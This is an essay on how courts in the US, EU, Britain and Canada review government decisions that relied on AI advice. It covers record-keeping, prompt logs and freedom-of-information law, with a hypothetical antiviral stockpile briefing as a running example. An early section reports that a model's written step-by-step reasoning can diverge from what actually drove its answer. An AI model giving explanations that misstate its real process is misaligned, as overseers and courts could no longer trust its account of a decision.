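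Ascher and Lewis leave open how their standards apply when AI plays a smaller part. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, suggest that a court should look more closely when Congress gave the agency broad discretion, when the AI did substantive work such as drafting or analysis, or when the decision affects people's rights or safety. A tool that finds a fact and names its source would get a light review. The stockpile briefing would probably get a strict one, since the model recommended what to do with a scarce drug.

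### When the stated reason may not be the real one

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, and Arvind Salem, a legal research intern, compares this to the problem of pretext. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, he warns that a model trained on social media might have picked up racist claims that influence its advice. He argues that an agency that follows such advice has relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider.

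Courts have the same difficulty with people, whose stated reasons may also hide their real ones, and they respond by policing the agency's procedures. Salem doubts that this is enough for AI. Human officials swear an oath, and whistleblower protections encourage them to be candid. An agency also has to use people, despite their flaws, but it can choose not to use a model.

His argument is strongest when the agency acts on a model's output without being able to check it, as with a score that ranks job applicants. It's weaker when the output is an argument that a person can verify. If a briefing includes the claim that most of the stock expires in June and the warehouse inventory confirms it, the expiry date is a sound reason, whatever led the model to include it. The hidden influence then matters mainly for what the model left out, since an official can check every sentence in a briefing and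 still not notice that it omits a cheaper drug.

In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping considers whether better prompting could solve the problem. Ping sets three requirements for an agency to use a tool lawfully: its conclusions must fit the evidence, its explanations must be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result, and those explanations must match the process the model actually followed. The third requirement comes from *Chenery*, because an explanation that a model writes after reaching its answer resembles an argument that a lawyer makes after a lawsuit begins.

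In early studies of arithmetic and logic problems, asking a model to work step by step improved accuracy and exposed the intermediate steps. Ping reports less encouraging findings since then. A model may generate steps that confirm an early guess, or produce sound steps and then give an answer that departs from them. Step-by-step answers contain fewer invented facts, but those that remain are harder to detect because the model's confidence rises with each step. Ping concludes that the method is too immature to solve the problem.

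This third requirement makes sense if the model effectively makes the decision, for example if it refuses a benefit and a clerk then confirms the refusal. It seems too strict if the model only gives advice. When an official relies on a human adviser's memo, courts ask whether the official gave genuine reasons that the evidence supports. They don't demand proof that the memo matches the adviser's private thinking.

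### The Transportation Department's plan

Courts may soon test these arguments. Ascher and Lewis cite reporting that senior officials at the Transportation Department, which lost both *State Farm* and *Overton Park*, plan to use Google's Gemini to draft proposed rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds".

Fast drafting isn't unlawful in itself. Agencies publish proposed rules for public comment, and courts normally review only the final rule, with its explanation and record. The speed of drafting hardly matters if Gemini writes a draft in 30 seconds and engineers then spend six months checking it.

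Staff may consider only the options that appear in the draft. Suppose the department asks Gemini for a rule that repeals a braking standard for heavy trucks. Because the prompt asks for a repeal, the draft compares only repealing the standard with keeping it. Staff correct the figures and legal citations, but nobody considers applying the standard to new trucks alone. The department would then have repeated its mistake from *State Farm*, where it overlooked an airbag-only rule. A saved prompt would show a court why the option was left out.

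The log could also help the department. If an engineer ran a second prompt asking for intermediate options, and the final rule explained why each was worse, the department would have good evidence that it had considered the alternatives. The department would still need the engineers' data on braking distances and costs, because Gemini's statement that an option is too expensive isn't evidence of what it costs.

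Public comments are the other weak point. Agencies must consider the significant ones, and a federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may break that duty. The DOGE proposal allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment. A recent air pollution rule attracted 700,000 comments, which one person would review in just under two hours at that rate. The Transportation Department could do better by having staff read a random sample of comments alongside Gemini's summaries and record how often the summaries missed the main point. That would give a court a measured error rate for a repeatable task, which is the kind of validation Coglianese accepts.

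### Auditing the tool as well as the decision

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that the law itself needs to change. Agencies have become so complex that courts and the public struggle to follow them, and the usual remedy of adding procedure has made them slower without making them easier to understand. The air pollution rule changed only one number, but it took three years and needed a 200-page explanation. Meanwhile, agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI.

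The first of his three proposals is a Model and System Dossier, which would extend the administrative record. For each AI system used in an agency's action, the dossier would document the system's purpose, the versions used, and how the agency evaluated and monitored it.

A judge reviewing the stockpile decision would want both the dossier and the decision record. The dossier could show how reliable the tools usually are, for example that model D summarises hospital data accurately in 96% of tests. Only the decision record could show that the search tool dropped a bulletin on drug resistance on 14 January, but the record couldn't show whether the tool often drops important documents. The department could reuse the same dossier for every briefing.

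The second proposal, Caputo's material-model-change trigger, would require new process when a software update amounts to amending a rule. An agency can't normally amend a regulation without following the required procedure, but it could change how a regulation works by updating the software that applies it. Suppose a benefits agency installs a new model version and refusals rise from 10% of applications to 18%, with no change in the applicants. The agency would in practice be applying a stricter rule, even though the wording is the same. The trigger would matter less for the health department's drafting tool, which doesn't apply a rule to anyone.

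Judges often defer to an agency's expertise on technical questions. Under Caputo's third proposal, deference to audit, they would instead check whether the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would defer if it had. This would give agencies a reason they currently lack to test their tools properly.

Deference would be safer for repeated tasks, such as sorting claims, than for one-off choices, such as the ozone limit, where a tool's general accuracy proves little. For a decision like the stockpile release, the audit should support the secretary's own reasons, not replace them.

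### Does a fuller record mainly help challengers?

Government lawyers may well dislike this much documentation, since an opponent can quote every abandoned prompt and deleted sentence. The humanities case partly supports their concern. In 2025, before the plaintiffs had the prompts and emails, McMahon found that they were likely to win their First Amendment claim but hadn't shown the same for their claim that DOGE lacked authority. With the fuller record, they won on both claims and on an equal protection claim they had since added.

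But the thin record didn't keep the government from losing the First Amendment argument. It also damaged the government's credibility, because the judge concluded that officials had misrepresented the record as complete and hadn't searched for documents in good faith. The government lost because of its process, and the documents proved how that process had worked.

The objection has more force in an ordinary case. Courts usually presume that officials did their jobs properly and that an agency has submitted the whole record, so a challenger needs good evidence to look beyond that record. An access log showing that the secretary opened no sources weakens the presumption, which gives a careless agency a legal incentive to record as little as it can. That is a reason to make logs compulsory instead of leaving them to the agency's discretion.

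An agency that decides carefully has more to gain from such a record, because *Overton Park* protects an official who wrote down reasons at the time. The log can also prove that someone considered an alternative, which staff may struggle to remember two years later.

Even a careful agency would face some extra arguments. Official B's cut to the passage on uncertainty may have been harmless, but the department would have to spend time explaining it. Courts can limit this burden by ignoring errors that made no difference, and agencies can often withhold internal drafts under the privilege for deliberations. It's less clear whether the search ranking belongs in the administrative record, which covers what decision-makers considered directly or indirectly. The drafting tool found the resistance bulletin but never passed it to the model. The department could argue that nobody considered the bulletin,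 and a challenger would answer that someone should have.

If the challenger won, the court would normally send the decision back. After reading the bulletin, the department could decide again, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after *Chenery*. With the log, staff would know to raise the twelve-document limit before asking for another briefing.

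## How do European, British and Canadian duties to give reasons apply?

In all three systems, if the law requires reasons for a decision, a public body that relied on AI advice must be able to give its own. None has a general rule that the body must also explain why it believed the AI's advice. A rationale written at the time is useful mainly for showing that the body already had its stated reasons when it decided, because courts are wary of reasons that first appear during a lawsuit.

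### The EU's own institutions

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state their reasons. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes reasoned decisions in the right to good administration, but it is addressed to the EU's own institutions and agencies. A national health ministry is bound mainly by national law, and also by general principles of EU law when it applies EU rules.

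If the European Commission released antivirals from a stockpile of its own after reading model D's briefing, it would have to explain the release clearly enough for a court to review it. It wouldn't have to mention the briefing, because the only opinions it must cite under Article 296 are those the treaties require.

In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to let a university import a Japanese electron microscope free of duty. The Commission had refused after a group of experts advised that a European microscope would do as well. It had always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information. One reason for the annulment was that nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the research in question. If a minister always signs a drafting tool's recommendations, a court could likewise ask what shows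 that the tool is reliable on the subject.

An EU institution can rarely make up for missing reasons by giving them later. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court held that a person must in principle receive the reasons together with the decision, and that learning them during the court case doesn't cure the failure to provide them. National law can be less strict. German authorities, for example, may supply missing reasons until the last court that examines the facts has finished with the case.

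### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals separate rights. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For such decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights could help Ms Novak. A caseworker refused her application for housing support 40 seconds after an AI system recommended refusal. The rights don't help someone who objects to the stockpile release, because it wasn't a decision about any individual.

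The word "solely" seems to exclude her, because a caseworker made the decision. *SCHUFA* (2023), however, concerned a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay loans. Banks nearly always refused applicants with a poor score. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even if a person made the final decision. Otherwise the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank couldn't give one because it wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

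*SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when a caseworker confirms a recommendation from the office's own system. A log showing that the caseworker accepted 398 of 400 recommendations would help Ms Novak argue that the system had in effect decided.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns the explanation a person can demand after an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data equal weight, and disclosed a score suggesting that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each of her details, and a year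 of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check what Dun & Bradstreet had told her.

The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form she can understand. A complex formula or an account of every step wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria therefore couldn't keep its rule that such requests are normally refused when they would reveal trade secrets.

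Because of the words "actually applied", the log is more useful here than the rationale. A plausible account of a refusal that a chatbot wrote afterwards wouldn't meet that standard. With the stored inputs and the same version of the system, the benefits office could run Ms Novak's case again with her income reduced to reflect the job she had just lost. If the recommendation changed to approval, she would have an explanation and a reason to challenge the refusal.

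Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who study automation bias as a legal problem, object to the very distinction between automated and human decisions. They argue that the law relies on people to make decisions fair and sound, and that people can't do that reliably if they defer to the machine. Ruschemeier (2023) adds that tools that only inform decisions, such as those on benefits, can affect far more people than any one official does.

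The experiments on faulty aids support the argument, although *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) notes that until recently the evidence came from aviation and other fields outside public administration. *SCHUFA* addresses part of the objection by treating some scores as decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act addresses another part, because its right to an explanation can apply even when a person made the final decision.

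A compulsory rationale could make this problem worse, because the office could produce the caseworker's typed reason as evidence that a person decided, and so avoid Article 22. A court should therefore compare the reason with the log. If the log shows that the caseworker typed "Does not meet criteria" in the last five of those 40 seconds, the reason is poor evidence of human judgement.

### Britain: no general duty, but candour in court

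British courts recognise no general common-law duty to give reasons. Many statutes require reasons for particular decisions, and courts require them where fairness demands it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the home secretary had to give life prisoners reasons for the minimum terms he set, because they couldn't otherwise tell whether he had made a mistake. A court might well not require reasons for a stockpile release, because it doesn't decide any individual's rights.

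Rejecting advice can also help create a duty to give reasons. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the Supreme Court held that councillors had to explain why they had approved a large housing development in a protected landscape against their planning officers' advice. When councillors follow their officers' advice, a court can usually find the reasons in the officers' report. If courts treated AI briefings the same way, a minister would need to write reasons only for disagreeing with the briefing, which would make agreement the easier choice.

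Courts are cautious about reasons that officials add later. In *Ermakov* (1995), a council had turned a homeless family away because it found nothing to support their claim of harassment abroad. During the lawsuit, the housing officer said that he had believed them and had refused for a different reason. The Court of Appeal rejected the new reason and held that later evidence may clarify the original reasons but should not normally replace them. Under *Nash* (2001), courts should also ask whether the new reasons are consistent with the old ones, and whether there is a real risk that someone wrote them to defend the decision.

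Once a court allows a challenge to proceed, the public body's duty of candour requires it to give a full and accurate account of how it decided, including facts that hurt its case. If a briefing from model D was the main basis for a release, the body should probably disclose that in its account.

A case from October 2026 shows both the value and the limits of a written record. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a senior prosecutor decided on 21 April to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. Her written record cited a court decision, *R v J*, three times. The Crown Prosecution Service disclosed the record on 7 October, and the boy's lawyers discovered that the decision did not exist.

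Eight days after the disclosure, the prosecutor said she had meant a different case. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in her record didn't appear in that case either. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the boy's challenge.

Without the record, nobody would have found the false citation. The record also helped the prosecutors, because disclosing it disposed of one of the boy's arguments. But it didn't show where the citation came from. The judgment doesn't mention AI, but the Guardian reported that it understood the source to be an AI summary in a web search. A saved copy of that search could have shown whether this was correct.

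In Tasmania, by contrast, the state conceded in September 2026 that a parole board's restrictions on a woman's speech were invalid. The board had relied on a document that cited non-existent cases (SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026)).

In British asylum decisions, facts that AI leaves out are harder to detect from a refusal letter than false citations. The Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* describes two Home Office tools that use GPT-4o, one to summarise interviews and one to answer questions about country policy. Either could omit an important fact. According to The Law Platform, one refusal letter relied on a Home Office note about Morocco that a judge concluded had apparently never existed. The applicant's side or the judge can look for a cited document, but they cannot tell from the letter whether a summary left out a threat the applicant described in the interview.

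In a March 2026 legal opinion, which does not bind courts, three barristers concluded that parts of the Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims are likely to be unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know about it (EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*).

Britain has also loosened its data protection rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law used to ban significant automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, and now permits them with safeguards. The change isn't retroactive. People can still get information about these decisions, comment on them, contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

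The new articles treat a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". A specific rationale written at the time would be good evidence of such involvement, unlike a stock phrase. The Information Commissioner's Office published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026). British courts may consider *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* but don't have to follow them.

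### Canada: the court reads the reasons first

Canadian law doesn't require reasons for every decision either, but where it does, courts focus their review on those reasons. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled against an official who had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. It held that the official's own reasons must justify the result, even if the result is reasonable, and that judges shouldn't write better ones. The more serious the effect on a person, the more the reasons must explain. Government lawyers can't repair them later. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports an example in which the court sent back a student's visa refusal.

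Most Canadian cases on software-assisted decisions involve Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays visa applications to immigration officers and offers them ready-made reasons for refusal. The immigration department says that Chinook doesn't use AI or recommend decisions. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) finds that judges don't object to the tool itself or automatically reject boilerplate, but they set a refusal aside if the reasons don't show that an officer considered the facts.

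*Mehrara* (Federal Court of Canada, 2024) is the most important of these cases for decision records. An Iranian chemical engineer wanted to study management in Canada so she could run a production business again. An officer using Chinook refused her a study permit, doubting that the course was a logical step. The judge found the refusal unreasonable because the applicant had explained the step in detail and the officer hadn't responded to her explanation.

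She had also asked for the officer's working notes and Chinook's spreadsheet, which the department deletes every day. The judge held that the court didn't need them, because her evidence and the officer's reasons showed the fault. In his view, working notes show what an officer thought along the way but aren't reasons. He warned, however, that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that such material could matter in other cases.

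The stockpile briefing could be one of those cases. The judge relied on evidence that Chinook doesn't rework or characterise an applicant's evidence. Model D did that with twelve documents, after its search tool had left out 19 others. A Canadian court that followed his reasoning would have good grounds to ask for the log.

Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from *Mehrara* that an official needn't disclose details of a tool unless the reasons themselves suggest that the tool improperly affected the decision. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, points out that applicants have to prove a tool's effect but often can't get the information they need to do so.

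Canada's government rules require more than its courts do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgement in decisions about clients, so it still applies when a person signs the decision. Under the 2023 text, departments must document the system's decisions and give a meaningful explanation of how and why each was made. Depending on the system's impact, they either publish a general explanation of common results or send the client an individual one with every refusal. For the systems with the greatest impact, a person must make the final decision.

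The directive also requires departments to obtain and keep every released version of any proprietary software in the system, and to keep the right to test it for a court case. That would let an investigator repeat a run years later, but a supplier of a closed language model is unlikely to hand over the model's weights. A later review proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent before its launch (*Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*). Like the AI Act's high-risk rules, the directive covers decisions about particular people or organisations, so the stockpile briefing would probably fall outside it.

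The clearest Canadian ruling on AI-written reasons concerns a private arbitrator. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* because every legal authority behind the arbitrator's reasoning was invented. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. The court had no log, but it inferred from the false citations that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the result, according to translated extracts published by the lawyer Barry Sookman (2026).

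That inference is reasonable but not certain, since he could have reached his own conclusion first and used AI only to find support for it. A dated note of his reasoning, written before the AI draft, would have helped him argue this. The court added that minor uses of AI might not invalidate an award, and that a court reviewing a public body's decision for reasonableness might uphold it despite such a defect.

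### What a rationale written at the time adds

| System | What the body must be able to say | Whether it can add reasons later | What the rationale adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | Why it decided, clearly enough for a court to review | In principle, no | A source for the official statement of reasons, and evidence that someone examined the advice |
| GDPR, for automated decisions | How it used the person's data to reach the result | Yes, because the explanation follows a request | Evidence of whether a person really decided |
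| United Kingdom | Sometimes nothing, until a challenge brings the duty of candour into play | To clarify, but not normally to replace | Proof that later evidence matches the original reasons |
| Canada | Where reasons are due, why the result follows from the facts and the law | Generally, no | The text that the court reviews, if the official adopts it as the reasons |

The rationale is likely to add most in Britain, because the law often lets a minister decide without writing anything down. If somebody challenges the stockpile release and the minister tells the court about the call from two hospital directors, the judge has to consider whether somebody came up with that reason later. The judge can rule this out if the record contains a rationale from 18:50 and an outside service's receipt from 18:52.

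In Canada, the label on the minister's text matters as well as when it was written. A court that follows *Mehrara* may ignore the text if the department files it as a working note, so the department should label it as the reasons for the decision. A separate entry should hold the questions that the minister wrote before opening the briefing.

A receipt doesn't improve a bad reason. A receipt for the prosecutor's record would have proved that she relied on *R v J* on 21 April, which nobody disputed, but the boy's lawyers needed to know where she had found the case.

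## Do mandatory records push candid advice off the record?

Mandatory records probably push some candid advice off the record, and politicians seem more likely than their officials to avoid being recorded. After the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings, members asked fewer questions but came better prepared. In Britain, researchers found little sign that freedom of information had made officials less candid, though some politicians have deleted messages or avoided official channels.

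### Saying less, or saying it elsewhere

Suppose Official A expects a journalist or a hostile lawyer to read the log of the stockpile briefing one day. The first prompt, on 14 January, asked what options the department had for the stockpile this winter. The question was sensible, but a newspaper could use it to claim that officials had no plan and asked a chatbot for one. Official A might avoid asking it, ask it on a personal phone instead, or ask for something safer, such as evidence for the existing policy.

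These reactions cause different problems. If Official A never asks, the log is accurate, but the draft setting out a half release is never written and the advice may be worse. If Official A asks on a phone, the advice may be just as good, but an investigator who reads the log will wrongly conclude that nobody looked for other options.

The remedies differ too. Limiting who can read the log might persuade Official A to ask the question, but it would do little to stop officials who use their phones because that's quicker.

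### What changed at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish all the transcripts, and to publish future ones after five years.

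Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said when they knew the public would read them. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses a dataset of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. It records the preferences members voiced as well as their votes, because a member could object to the chairman's proposal in the discussion and still vote for it. Members became less willing to voice disagreement after 1993. In a VoxEU summary, Meade and Stasavage add that members had once interrupted each other and spoken off the cuff, but prepared statements became more common.

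Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the transcripts from the same years. They followed the 19 members serving when Greenspan made his announcement, and separated discussion of the economy from discussion of what to do about interest rates. The table covers the second discussion. Its last column compares newcomers with colleagues who had 20 more years' experience in the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the pre-1993 average.

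| Per member, per meeting | Average before | Change after | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 308 | +30% | No clear difference |
| Statements | 6.3 | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | 1.4 | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | 4.2 | +45% | +78% |

The overall changes are weaker evidence than they look, because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed short interjections, and because the economy changed too. The comparison with newcomers largely avoids these problems, since everyone at a meeting had the same editors and discussed the same economy. Newcomers also had more reason to care about an outside audience, because few people yet knew how good they were. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rule had changed in October 1990, they found almost none of these differences.

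Newcomers reacted by citing more data and raising a wider range of topics in the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance. In the discussion of interest rates, they kept to a narrower range and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues then measured whether the topics a member raised came up later in what others said. Newcomers gained influence by this measure, including over Greenspan, so the researchers conclude that the better preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity. But a committee can take up a newcomer's topic without making a better decision about interest rates.

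A log of prompts might bring less of this benefit. Newcomers at the Federal Reserve did their extra preparation in private and were on the record only in the meeting. If an official prepares with a chatbot and the prompts are logged, the preparation is on the record too, and it may be safest to prepare less.

### The meeting before the meeting

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses a mathematical model to study how a committee would respond to having its transcripts published. The members want to make a good decision and to look competent. Competent experts tend to reach the same view, so open disagreement suggests that at least one of them is wrong. If the meeting is private, members can argue and then claim that they agreed all along. If the public can read the transcript, they have a reason to meet informally first, settle the argument off the record and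 show only agreement in the official meeting.

Publishing the transcript changes nothing if everyone attends the informal meeting. But if some members are absent, the group decides with less information, and the result is typically worse than under a closed process. In the stockpile case, the minister and two advisers might agree during a car ride on full release, without the one scientist who has read the bulletin on drug resistance.

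The voting record fits this account. According to Calomiris (2020), governors on the Federal Reserve's board in Washington cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, and the presidents of its regional banks cast 241. But from 1994 to 2013, governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissenting votes. Governors work in the same building, so they can easily settle a disagreement before a meeting.

The chair's power may also explain much of the united front, as the University of Texas (2025) argues. Informal meetings leave no transcripts that could be used to test this explanation. Swank and colleagues say only that the evidence is broadly consistent with their model.

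### Freedom of information in Britain

Three former prime ministers have complained about the effects of Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which came into force in 2005. Tony Blair said it made people cautious about recording frank conversations, David Cameron said it was "furring up the arteries of government", and Liz Truss claimed it made meetings impossible.

*The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010) found "very little evidence" that the Act had a significant chilling effect on candid advice, according to the BBC (2010). Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims* reports that a committee of MPs later called the evidence very limited but accepted that there might be some problem. The government then set up a commission under Lord Burns, which concluded that the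 Act was "generally working well" (Worthy and Hazell, *Disruptive or beneficial?*).

*As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* (Worthy, 2025) reviews the Act's first 20 years and distinguishes officials from politicians. Officials in central and local government told researchers that they would get into more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. If anything, the Act had made them take record-keeping more seriously. Authorities also had not begun to rely more heavily on the two exemptions that protect policy advice.

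Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Officials may not admit to an interviewer that they avoid writing things down, and an authority doesn't need an exemption for a conversation that nobody recorded. But the officials' explanation makes sense, because a file protects an official who gave a minister good advice, although it can also embarrass a minister who ignored that advice.

Worthy does see signs of a chill among senior politicians. An inquiry into a green heating subsidy in Northern Ireland that had run far over budget found that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings to frustrate information requests. In a pandemic group chat, Vaughan Gething, later first minister of Wales, said he was deleting the messages because "they can be captured in an FoI". Scotland's national clinical director described deleting messages as a "pre-bed ritual", just after someone in the chat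 had mentioned freedom of information.

If decision records also push candid advice off the record, the minister's written reasons are at greater risk than the log, because officials produce most of the log. A minister could meet the requirement with a bland sentence and explain the real reasons by phone.

Many people use private channels without meaning to hide anything. In 2022 the information commissioner found that ministers and staff at the Department of Health and Social Care had used them extensively, though not to avoid disclosure. The practice is more serious when apps delete messages automatically. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed air strikes in Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal, where the national security adviser had set messages to disappear.

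A month later the National Archives reminded agencies that their staff, like White House staff, have 20 days to copy official messages from personal accounts to official ones. E Pluribus Unum's *U.S. National Archives reminds all officials that public records on Signal must* reproduces the reminder, which warned that automatic deletion could permanently destroy federal records. Marco Rubio, the acting head of the National Archives, had been a member of the Signal group.

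### What is different about a prompt

The Federal Reserve and British studies examined speech and paperwork, so any conclusion about AI is an inference. There are reasons to expect a stronger effect with AI.

Officials often write prompts before they know what they think. A new official might type, "What happens if we run out of antivirals in March?" In the past, the official would have asked a colleague in person, and nobody would have written the question down. Keeping every prompt therefore records a stage of thinking that governments have rarely recorded, and that even the Federal Reserve's transcripts miss because they begin after members have done their reading.

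Software also records prompts automatically, and an investigator can search ten thousand of them for an embarrassing word in a few seconds. A user who deletes a chat may wrongly believe that the provider no longer has it, much as members of the Federal Reserve's committee believed that staff had erased the tapes.

Rivals could exploit the prompts too. If the company that makes the antiviral learned that officials had asked the AI for the highest price they could justify paying, it would know how hard to bargain. A foreign government that saw the prompts would learn which shortages the department feared. Pushing officials onto personal accounts would increase this risk, because the department can't secure those accounts.

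Candour in existing logs doesn't show that officials will stay candid once they know the rules. In 2025 reporters used Washington state's public records law to obtain chatbot conversations from two cities. They found alleged bid-rigging and a mayor's letter, half of which came word for word from ChatGPT, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). The people who typed those prompts may not have realised that the public could ask for them, but most officials will realise it after a few more such stories.

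### Some questions officials shouldn't be asking

One reply to the objection is that some restraint would do officials good. The city of Kingsland, Georgia, passed an ordinance on data centres, most of it written by ChatGPT, without a public hearing. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes chat logs, obtained by the publication Transformer, which show that the city manager then asked ChatGPT to reword a text so that it wouldn't sound as if the city had broken the law. The public loses nothing if the prospect of disclosure stops an official from making such a request.

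The reply is good, but it covers only some prompts. The city manager's request and a new official's naive question about antivirals would be in the same log, and fear of publicity would discourage both. It might discourage the naive question more, since someone determined to hide something has more reason to find another channel. The city manager could have made the request on a private account, and then the public would have lost the evidence while the manager behaved no more honestly.

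A department can reduce this problem by telling officials which prompts could lead to discipline. It could promise never to discipline anyone for asking a basic question or testing an unpopular option, and state that asking for help to conceal a breach of the law is misconduct. Newspapers could still criticise officials for prompts the department had promised not to punish, so the promise works best if few outsiders can read the prompts while those officials are still in their jobs.

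### Does the law already protect prompts?

The deliberative process privilege, part of Exemption 5 to the US Freedom of Information Act, protects the internal opinions and recommendations that agencies consider when making a decision. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Deliberative Process Privilege*, the privilege's purposes include encouraging frank discussion and preventing the early release of policies that an agency hasn't adopted.

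The privilege has limits. An agency can choose to release privileged material. If it refuses, it must show that disclosure would foreseeably harm an interest the privilege protects, as the government did for asylum officers' recommendations in *Amara Emuwa v. DHS* (2024). The privilege also lapses once a record is 25 years old, according to the text quoted in the Department of Justice's *Exemption 5*.

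In 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development cited the privilege to withhold more than 100 documents about how staff had used AI to pick regulations for repeal. The labels on these documents included "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input". John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that the privilege exists so that people can speak frankly to each other, and that computers "are not entitled to candor". Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard, was more sympathetic. He compared some AI use to an ordinary web search, which nobody discloses, and said people often need several prompts to work through a problem.

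Both are partly right, because the privilege protects officials' tentative opinions, which a prompt can contain but an output does not. If Official A typed that the hospital forecast looked weak and asked how to plan without it, the prompt would contain such an opinion. Releasing the output may still reveal what the official asked.

Standing instructions have the weakest claim to the privilege. The name of one withheld file, "RegulatoryAnalysisPrompt.pdf", suggests that staff meant to reuse the prompt. A prompt that an agency applies to hundreds of cases works like a rule, as the question about DEI did for the humanities grants. Harper, who studies government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, warns that if the privilege covers prompts, agencies could hide nearly any policy that involved an algorithm.

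A September 2026 article from the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition reported that no court had published a decision on whether federal or state disclosure laws cover officials' conversations with chatbots. Colorado Springs had refused to release its mayor's chatbot conversations, partly on the ground that they were deliberative, while the Texas transport department had released many of its employees' conversations.

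In Britain, section 35 of the Freedom of Information Act covers the development of government policy, and section 36 covers material whose release would be likely to inhibit frank advice or discussion. Under both, an authority must release the information unless the public interest favours secrecy. The Campaign for Freedom of Information explains that the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal consider two arguments for secrecy separately. The "safe space" argument is that ministers need privacy while they decide, so it weakens once they have decided. The "chilling effect" argument is that disclosure will make people less frank in future, so it can outlast the decision.

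If someone requested the stockpile record in January, while the minister was still deciding, the department would have a strong safe-space argument for withholding it. By the following winter, it would have to rely mainly on the chilling effect, and researchers have found little evidence of that effect among officials. The requests for Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history didn't test either exemption, because his department refused the first one on grounds of cost.

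### A personal chatbot is not a private conversation

Officials who move to a personal chatbot may get less privacy than they expect. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on 31 documents recording a businessman's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He was facing fraud charges and had used Claude to outline his defence. He later shared the results with his lawyers, who argued that the conversations were privileged.

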